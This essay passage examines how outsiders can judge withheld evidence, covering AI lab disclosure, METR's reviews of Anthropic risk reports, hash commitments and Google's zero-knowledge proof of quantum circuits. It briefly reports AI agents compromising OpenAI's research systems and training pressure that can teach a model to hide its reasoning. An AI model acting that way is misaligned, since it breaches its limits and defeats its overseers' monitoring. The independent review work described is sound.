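With the rule in place, silence lowers an outsider's estimate of a laboratory's score only from 50% to 44%. Laboratories that scored 40% and aren't covered by the rule would have published without it, but now they can stay silent because outsiders can't tell them apart from laboratories that have no choice. Only 15 of the 75 silent laboratories are withholding a score voluntarily, so an outsider who treated silence as an admission of failure would usually be wrong.

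Silence is even harder to interpret when a rule bans publishing only dangerous results. If the tasks involved hacking, a government might forbid laboratories to publish scores of 80% or more. If every laboratory had a score, those with 60% would publish and the rest would stay silent. The silent laboratories would average 48%, but they would include those with the highest scores as well as the lowest, and only those with 40% would be close to the average.

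Outsiders sometimes don't know that a rule restricts what insiders can say. Until 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or mention the agreements. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements. While the agreements were in force, a former employee's silence about safety was only weak evidence that the employee had no complaints.

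### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies that build large AI models on how much they disclose about those models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about the data and computing power they used for training.

The fall overstates how much individual companies changed, because the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria and the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, some companies already in the index dropped sharply. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta went from 60 to 31, though the criteria changed between those two scores.

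A low score can also mean that nobody asked the company for the missing information, so it isn't always a sign of secrecy. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 index, while the index team prepared the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Developers that wrote reports for the 2024 edition revealed new information on an average of nearly 17 of the 100 items.

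In Dye's model, a company may be silent because it lacks the information. That can't explain silence about computing power, because every company knows roughly how much it used. But a company may want to hide the figure from competitors even if it isn't embarrassing, so outsiders can infer from its silence only that it sees some disadvantage in disclosing the figure.

Outsiders can also be too suspicious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems from professional competitions, their median forecast was 62%, but the best model reached 82%. Many respondents had expected laboratories to withhold high scores that would bring more scrutiny. The laboratories published high scores anyway, perhaps because customers want models that are good at security.

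### Disputes over unfavourable findings

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The new rules included a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Current and former staff said the company was reluctant to release research that made its Gemini models look worse than a rival's, and had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look hostile. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security weaknesses and regularly published such work after warning the companies affected. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

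A six-month delay would make the public record out of date, but the alleged filter would make it misleading. Suppose Gemini won half of a hundred comparisons with a rival, and the company published every win but only one in five losses. Readers would see 50 wins and 10 losses, and might conclude that Gemini wins 83% of the time.

A similar dispute at OpenAI concerned jobs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects but, because its products caused these problems, also had to build solutions. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had widened the scope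 of its economic research, which covered possible disruption as well as benefits.

Outsiders can't settle either dispute, because they can't see the unpublished papers. But silence about jobs should count as stronger evidence of selective release than silence about hacking. OpenAI has data on how people use its products at work, and no safety rule prevents it from publishing totals. If it released a series of studies on productivity and none on lost work, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that it was choosing which results to release. They would have less reason to suspect this if it had published little on either subject.

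### Proofs that outsiders can check

Selective release matters much less when each published result contains its own evidence. A mathematical proof is equally valid whether it was the laboratory's only attempt or its one success in a thousand attempts. But readers who want to know how good the laboratory's model is at mathematics need to know about the failures.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an unreleased model. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The company was more open in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that these covered 372 groups of results, and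 that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That suggests a success rate of about 9%, or lower if we count only complete solutions, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

When somebody else sets the questions, outsiders know how many a lab's model was given, even if the model itself is secret. This was the case in First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians gave AI developers a week to solve ten unpublished research problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, leaving at least five that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought were probably right.

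Mistakes in the October release were found quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts the same day.

About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that such code is a strong signal, but that readers should first run some tests on it if an AI wrote it, and that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. One test is whether the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper. According to a passage from the same post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to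 prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. Readers could discover the gap because both the paper and the code were public.

Some mathematicians still object to closed models. More than two dozen Fields Medalists warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An advisory group that OpenAI had helped assemble asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but declined this request, saying it needed to keep evaluating its internal models to develop tools for science. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. This limits what mathematicians can learn about how the model found its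 proofs, but they don't have to trust OpenAI about whether the proofs are right.

### Figures that rest on internal records

Outsiders have to trust OpenAI about how much research its AI agents can do. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, published on 18 November, gave figures for tasks its researchers had handed to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) summarises the figures. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

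The mix of tasks also changed, so the agents may have improved less than their success rate did. Suppose there are only easy tasks, on which agents succeed 60% of the time, and hard ones, on which they succeed 10% of the time. If 26% of the tasks were easy in March and 72% in October, because researchers had learned which tasks to give the agents, the overall rate would go from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The mix probably didn't shift enough to explain the whole increase, but only OpenAI has the records that would show how much it contributed.

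OpenAI's reported success rates also depend on how it counts successes. In the first OpenAI *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from September, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a third of the outcomes were uncertain and all of those tasks had really failed, a reported rate of 60% would mean a true rate of 40%. A task could also count as successful if a person had stepped in, as happened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Readers can't compare OpenAI's 46% with Anthropic's 26%, which was measured differently. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research led by its model Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, where "led" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude itself supplied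 some of the ratings.

Outsiders can check the general direction of these claims on models that the companies have released. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models and eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the result. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models more broadly and concluded that these capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. These results make it more believable that OpenAI's agents improved considerably, but they don't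 confirm the 46%.

OpenAI also disclosed problems that a company interested only in praise might have left out. Its researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. The September report described how agents had compromised the company's research systems in July, after which OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. At the same time, Pachocki published a warning that called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). These admissions make it less likely that OpenAI was hiding all its bad news. They are weaker evidence that its success rates are accurate, because a warning that AI is dangerously powerful is also a claim to investors that it is powerful.

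Suppose OpenAI would publish an impressive trend 90% of the time if its agents had improved greatly, and 30% of the time if they had improved only a little, because it has many measures to choose from. The published trend would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, and an outsider who started at even odds between the two possibilities should become 75% confident that the agents had improved greatly.

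Later reports could be more informative, even if OpenAI stops publishing some of the figures. OpenAI has now shown that it measures success on tasks of different lengths, so it could no longer use Dye's excuse of not having the information. If the figure for long tasks disappeared from the next report without explanation, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it had got worse.

### Do laboratory staff forecast progress better?

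People who work at AI laboratories often expect faster progress than outsiders do, and they can use models months before the public. Nobody appears to have published a scored comparison of the two groups' forecasts, so outsiders can judge only indirectly which group's are more accurate.

The survey that Epoch AI examined shows how well people can forecast without special access. Most of the 421 forecasters found the survey through X or a newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, but the analysis doesn't separate laboratory employees from everyone else.

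| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

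Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, so inside information could not have improved them much. The revenue forecast had more room for improvement, and the companies knew more about their revenue than the public did. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Knowing the correct starting figure would therefore have removed less than a quarter of the error. To do much better, an insider would have needed to foresee that revenue would grow nearly fivefold.

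An earlier tournament, in 2022, compared AI experts with superforecasters. You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The headline of QOSHE's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) concludes that "they were all wrong", but the experts were considerably less wrong, which suggests that knowing the field helped. The result is weak evidence about whether access to secret results helps, since an AI expert need not work at a leading laboratory.

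Insiders' best-known forecasts are hard to score from outside. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. It was plainly not yet true of programming in general. In 2025 OpenAI announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it reported that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, Pachocki predicted big leaps ahead. The mathematics OpenAI published later that year fits this well, but the forecast was too vague to score properly.

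### Evidence, selection, pay and company culture

If laboratory staff do expect faster progress, private evidence is one plausible reason. OpenAI's employees knew what its mathematical model could do before anyone outside saw the proofs. This advantage should be greatest for forecasts about the next few months. Someone who has used an unreleased model knows roughly what the public will see when it comes out, but has much less of an advantage in forecasting 2035.

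Selection could produce the same difference in opinion without any private evidence. Suppose 20% of AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and these researchers are four times as likely as others to join a leading laboratory. Half of the laboratory's recruits would then hold this view on their first day. Epoch AI's survey shows how strong such effects can be. Half of its respondents expected such machines by 2030, even though the organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter.

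Pay may also matter, because many employees own shares that are worth more if investors expect rapid progress. Employees also work with people who have seen the same internal results and heard the same explanations. Agreement among a thousand employees may therefore provide little more evidence than the opinion of one well-informed employee.

Outsiders could also apply Trammell's distinction between learned and prior beliefs by asking employees whether they already expected rapid progress when they joined or changed their minds after using internal models. Former employees who have sold their shares are useful sources if they are free to speak. Nobody seems to have collected this information systematically.

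Even a good record on short-range forecasts would not settle the larger disagreements. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reported a similar result for biological risk. The people who best predicted the outcome of a trial of AI help with laboratory work put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. That difference is small given how widely individuals disagreed.

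For now, it seems reasonable to give a laboratory employee's specific forecasts for the next six months more weight than an equally able outsider's, and the employee's long-range forecasts only slightly more. Employees have an interest in the answer, but dismissing their forecasts for that reason would have been a mistake in 2026, when people inside OpenAI had already seen the mathematical results that surprised outsiders.

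### MIRI's secret research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, was studying how to keep advanced AI under control long before most laboratories existed. It published a research agenda in 2014, but its *2018 update* (2018) announced new research that would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected publication to improve safety.

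MIRI worried that a better understanding of AI might help others build dangerous systems sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy would at least generate data about the consequences of withholding research. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

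MIRI's policy, like a general ban on publication, meant that it would have published little whether its research was going well or badly. Donors and other researchers could therefore infer almost nothing from its silence and had to judge it mainly by its earlier public work.

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, criticised its secrecy, arguing that when researchers keep their ideas secret because they consider them dangerous, nobody can check their work, and to outsiders they appear to have produced nothing. In a 2021 essay about her time there, she recalled that managers had told researchers not to ask what their colleagues were working on, since an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. If so, even people inside MIRI lost much of the criticism that normally helps researchers find mistakes.

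One person who replied to Taylor accepted that people could lie about private insights without being found out, but argued that spreading an idea that might help someone build a world-ending machine would be worse. They proposed that donors could support researchers who keep their work private, much as universities support tenured professors, while nobody else accepted those researchers' opinions or instructions because of hidden work.

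A donor might sensibly fund secret research with a one in ten chance of success if success would be valuable enough. But at the same odds, a researcher who abandoned a project on the assumption that MIRI had probably already solved the problem would be wrong nine times in ten. Another participant in the discussion added that many people in AI claim to have important secrets, so without other evidence, outsiders should assume the chance is close to zero that any particular person's secrets could produce human-level AI.

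That argument is strong against claims to know how to build such a machine, since nearly all of those claims must be false. It is weaker against a modest claim, such as that a particular line of research is a dead end, because many researchers could be right about that at once and they have less to gain from making it up.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Outsiders could believe this without supporting evidence, because an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to invent a failure. Those who had assumed that MIRI was secretly close to a solution had been too optimistic. But the failure doesn't show that the secrecy was a mistake, since MIRI could not have known in advance which ideas would be useless.

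MIRI then moved away from technical research. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* set out a new emphasis on policy and public outreach. According to a copy of its research page kept by Longterm Wiki, by March 2026 its main aim was to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and its researchers were studying how governments could do so. MIRI argues for this in public, so critics can examine its reasons. Much of its earlier secret work remains unpublished, so other researchers could spend years on ideas that MIRI has already tried and abandoned.

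## Ways to support a claim without revealing the evidence

A colleague who can't show the chemist the battery data can still offer something to check. They could let a third person read the data and report back, publish a sealed record to open later, prove one narrow fact about the data, or predict the results of tests that someone else will run. People have tried all four methods, mostly in cryptography and AI. Each method supports some premises of the argument for deference much better than others.

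### The panel that vouched for Skipjack

In April 1993 the US government announced Clipper, a plan for chips that would encrypt phone calls and computer messages with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Two agents would each hold part of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could combine the parts and listen in. Critics suspected that the cipher also contained a trapdoor, and the government offered to let outside experts read the design and publish their findings.

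*Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reported that NIST invited 11 experts, on condition that they get security clearances and not reveal how the cipher worked. Six declined. Of the five who accepted, one worked at Sandia, a government-owned weapons laboratory, and another worked at AT&T on a telephone that used the chip.

Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) wrote in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that a full evaluation of the Skipjack cipher would have taken many years of work, so their panel mainly examined how the NSA had designed and tested it. The panel met twice, for three days each time. The NSA told them that dozens of its people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The panel also ran several tests of its own, on an NSA computer and with help from NSA programmers.

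The panel concluded that trying every key would remain too expensive for 30 to 40 years, that there was no significant risk of a shortcut, and that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. Outsiders could reach the first conclusion without a clearance, so they needed the panel only for its judgment about shortcuts. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than the one in DES, so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for a search to become as cheap as a search for a DES key was in 1993.

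The more likely the panel was to notice a trapdoor, the more its clean verdict should have raised people's confidence in the cipher. Suppose it had a 30% chance of catching a trapdoor and would never have raised a false alarm. A clean verdict would then be about 1.4 times as likely for a sound cipher as for one with a trapdoor, and would move someone from 50% to 59% confidence that the cipher was sound. With an 80% chance of catching a trapdoor, the ratio would be 5 and the confidence 83%. The panel met for six days, which suggests its chance was closer to 30%. The NSA's own testing was far more thorough, but it could reassure only people who already believed the NSA.

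The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and open analysis supported the panel. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found an attack slightly faster than trying every key, but it worked only on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. Nobody has published a practical shortcut against the full cipher. But one round is a thin margin, and the panel had given no hint of it. It could hardly have done so, because the attack used a technique that was new to the open literature.

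The more embarrassing flaw was in a part of Clipper that the panel had put off reviewing until a later report. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival product, had complained that the panel was looking at only a portion of the system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption but disable the feature that gave police access. The chip protected that feature with a 16-bit checksum, which has only about 65,000 possible values, so a user could try values until one worked. The panel's verdict on the cipher was correct, but it didn't show that Clipper as a whole was sound, as some people had assumed.

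### Reading AI laboratories' unredacted reports

METR has done similar work for Anthropic, which publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe but removes some details. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full text of one report with the public version. METR asked what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic had given good reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified. The only ones that affected its assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into a new model and how two versions differed, and Anthropic added a description of what it had removed on those two points.

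Anthropic had told METR that it put negligible pressure on its model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details during the review, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

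METR (2026) was harsher about a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

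Outsiders could easily double count this agreement, because even a reviewer who has read the confidential files may base part of a judgement on public information. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An outsider who had already taken those weeks into account should discount METR's verdict a little.

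A reviewer can sometimes help readers most by reporting how a private report differs in tone from the public one. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

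METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much the company's progress had sped up. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. They accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that on well-specified tasks the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

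Outsiders can examine only part of the basis for the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. More readers would have been especially valuable for such evidence, because one of them might have thought of a better interpretation.

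Many people deferred to METR's assessment anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that it led many to expect faster progress, and noted that it fitted what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. It was reasonable to give the assessment considerable weight, since METR had spent weeks with the records and had criticised Anthropic before. But METR and Anthropic drew on the same internal data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate measurements would be.

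### Who chooses the reviewers and what they may say

Holders of evidence usually choose who reviews it, as Anthropic chose METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and only powers that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule against evaluators holding shares in the company or depending on it financially, but the rule doesn't cover social ties.

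METR's published criticisms are the best reply to this concern, because a reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called its evidence inadequate. Friendship might still influence closer judgements, such as whether to describe a threshold as crossed or only plausibly crossed, and outsiders can't check those.

The rules about what reviewers may say have varied too. In 2025, Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and they kept all their conclusions. For the two November reviews, METR secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended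 on anything redacted.

A company's power to block an unfavourable review need not weaken a favourable one. Suppose a reviewer would approve 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3, whether or not the company could have blocked a rejection. But an approval is weaker evidence if the company can secretly hire several reviewers and publish only one approval. With three independent reviewers, it would get at least one approval for 99.9% of sound reports and 66% of unsound ones, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. Companies could prevent this by announcing each review before it starts, because outsiders would then notice if one never appeared.

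The scope of the review also matters. For the February 2026 report, METR judged Anthropic's argument but not whether the company was right to leave out the private evidence behind it, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reader who remembered the 2025 review might have assumed that METR had judged both.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally to relying on reviewers' private judgement. Accountants check a company's books against rules that readers can look up, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people will lose control of an AI system. An outsider who trusts a reviewer's overall verdict on that risk is therefore trusting a second judgement whose reasons are partly hidden. Reviewers are more reliable on narrow questions, such as whether someone miscounted a survey. They can also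 describe hidden evidence without revealing it, as American intelligence analysts must do with their sources. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's statement on lattices was easier to trust than any of these reviews because other experts could read the same papers.

### Sealing a document with a hash

Holders can also commit to a statement of what they believe now and reveal it later, using a *hash function*, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello world" into 64 characters beginning with b94d27b9, and "Hello World" into 64 quite different characters beginning with a591a6d4. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash, so publishing a hash commits a person to one document without showing it.

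Suppose the colleague writes "The method fails with electrolyte B" in March and publishes the hash. In September the rule against sharing ends and the colleague releases the sentence. The chemist hashes it, gets the same 64 characters, and knows that the colleague had written exactly those words by March.

The colleague should add a long random number to the sentence before hashing it, and release the number in September too. Otherwise, if there are only two electrolytes, the chemist could hash the sentence for each of them in March and see which one matched.

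Scientists used anagrams for the same purpose long before computers. A commenter on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* recalled that Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as a jumble of letters and explained it two years later. Anagrams were an unreliable way to do this, because the same letters can often spell something else. When Galileo circulated one about Saturn in 1610, the astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged it into a message about two moons of Mars.

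A matching hash proves that the colleague had written that exact sentence before publishing the hash, but the sentence could still be false. The colleague could also publish one hash for "the method works" and another for "the method fails", then open only the one that turned out to be right. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 sealed documents would cover every possible set of answers. Commitments are therefore impressive only if holders publish all their hashes in one place and later open every one.

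In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used programs. Most of the flaws had no fix yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of its reports and promised to release the reports after the flaws were fixed. At first, readers could tell only that Anthropic had committed to some documents. They get stronger evidence once the software's maintainers confirm and fix a flaw and readers can check that Anthropic had described the same one in April.

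Dates on sealed descriptions can also help outsiders avoid counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic and OpenAI separately announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. If each company sealed a description before they shared findings with each other, then once the descriptions are opened, readers will be able to check whether the two found the same weakness independently.

### Proving that a circuit exists

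A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has one ball of each colour, and the balls are otherwise identical. A friend wants to prove to him that their colours differ. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the friend saw no difference, she would guess correctly half the time, and would get 20 answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

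At the end of March 2026 Google used a much more elaborate version. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin with fewer resources. They wanted people to replace vulnerable systems sooner without giving attackers instructions, so they withheld the *circuits*, the exact lists of operations the computer would carry out. But they worried that an unsupported claim could itself do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other researchers to adopt the same method and reported that the team had consulted the US government.

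The secret circuits add two points on the curve, which is the most computationally demanding step of the attack. Google published a program that simulates such a circuit on an ordinary computer for 9,024 inputs and stops if any answer is wrong. The program derives the inputs from a hash of the circuit, so the team could not simply pick easy ones. It also counts *qubits*, the quantum computer's units of memory, and *Toffoli gates*, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. Google ran the program on its secret circuits and published a short cryptographic proof that they had passed.

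Google proved in this way that it had one circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability below 1 in 10³⁹. A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1 in 10,000 inputs would pass about 41% of the time, but the attack can tolerate such rare errors.

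The proof did not cover the rest of the announcement. The whole attack needs about 28 of these additions. With some extra steps, that comes to about 81 million Toffoli gates for the first circuit, within the 90 million that Google stated, and readers could follow the calculation in the paper. Google also estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish the attack in minutes. No cryptographic proof can confirm that estimate, because it depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built yet.

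Within its narrow scope, the proof was better than a cleared reviewer, because anyone could check it without trusting an expert's honesty or skill. Aaronson wrote that he had never before seen a new mathematical result announced this way. The method suits circuits because a computer can test whether a circuit works. It would help the chemist much less, because the colleague could prove that a secret file lists 300 failed cells but not that its numbers came from real cells.

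### A forged proof and a rediscovery

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits showed that people had to trust Google's software after all. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof for a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates. The claim was false, but Google's original software accepted the proof because bugs in the checking program let a wrong count through. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version of their paper on 15 April. Their claims about the circuits were unaffected.

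Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge systems "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. People who had accepted Google's first proof as conclusive were right about the circuits, but the proof had given them less reason to be certain than they thought.

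The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, described circuits with slightly more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates, and published the code. By September, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open contest had produced a circuit with fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than either Google's or Schrottenloher's.

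| Circuit with few qubits | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Could others read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, June | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| *ECDSA.Fail*, September | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

The three teams counted resources in slightly different ways, so small differences between their figures mean little. But Schrottenloher's work was strong independent confirmation that Google's figures were achievable, and it gave other researchers something to improve.

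Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement and co-wrote the paper, had not expected the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he explained that the most resource-intensive part of the calculation is a multiplication, and that his team had already published, in a paper on another subject, a more compact way to multiply. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the rest.

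Gidney gave three reasons to expect such secrets to fail or cause trouble: announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten for it. He concluded that researchers "should just publish openly". Aaronson had reached a similar view after the cryptographers he most respected told him that decades of experience favoured publishing, although Google's decision had reminded him of the physicists who worked out in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish it.

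This advice is good for attacks that need a computer nobody has built, because two months of secrecy hardly helped defenders. It is less clearly good for a flaw that attackers could use immediately, since many organisations can install a fix within two months. Trail of Bits notes that the usual practice is to wait about 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing the details. The company thinks a zero-knowledge proof can persuade people to install the fix but can't replace publishing the details afterwards.

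Gidney's first two reasons also apply to other ways of announcing a hidden result. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, rivals learned that such weaknesses existed. A zero-knowledge proof would have made the announcement more convincing, but it would also have required the companies to state which system was weak and how.

### Scoring the holder's predictions

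A researcher who can't share their evidence about the world can show its value by predicting what other people will observe. Suppose an independent laboratory is about to test 20 cells, half of which it expects to fail, and the researcher predicts the result for each one. Someone who understood the failures might be right 85% of the time, and someone who was guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the researcher gets 17 right, that result is about 220 times more probable for someone who understands the failures than for someone who is guessing. A few good predictions prove little, because four correct out of five would give a ratio of only about 2.5.

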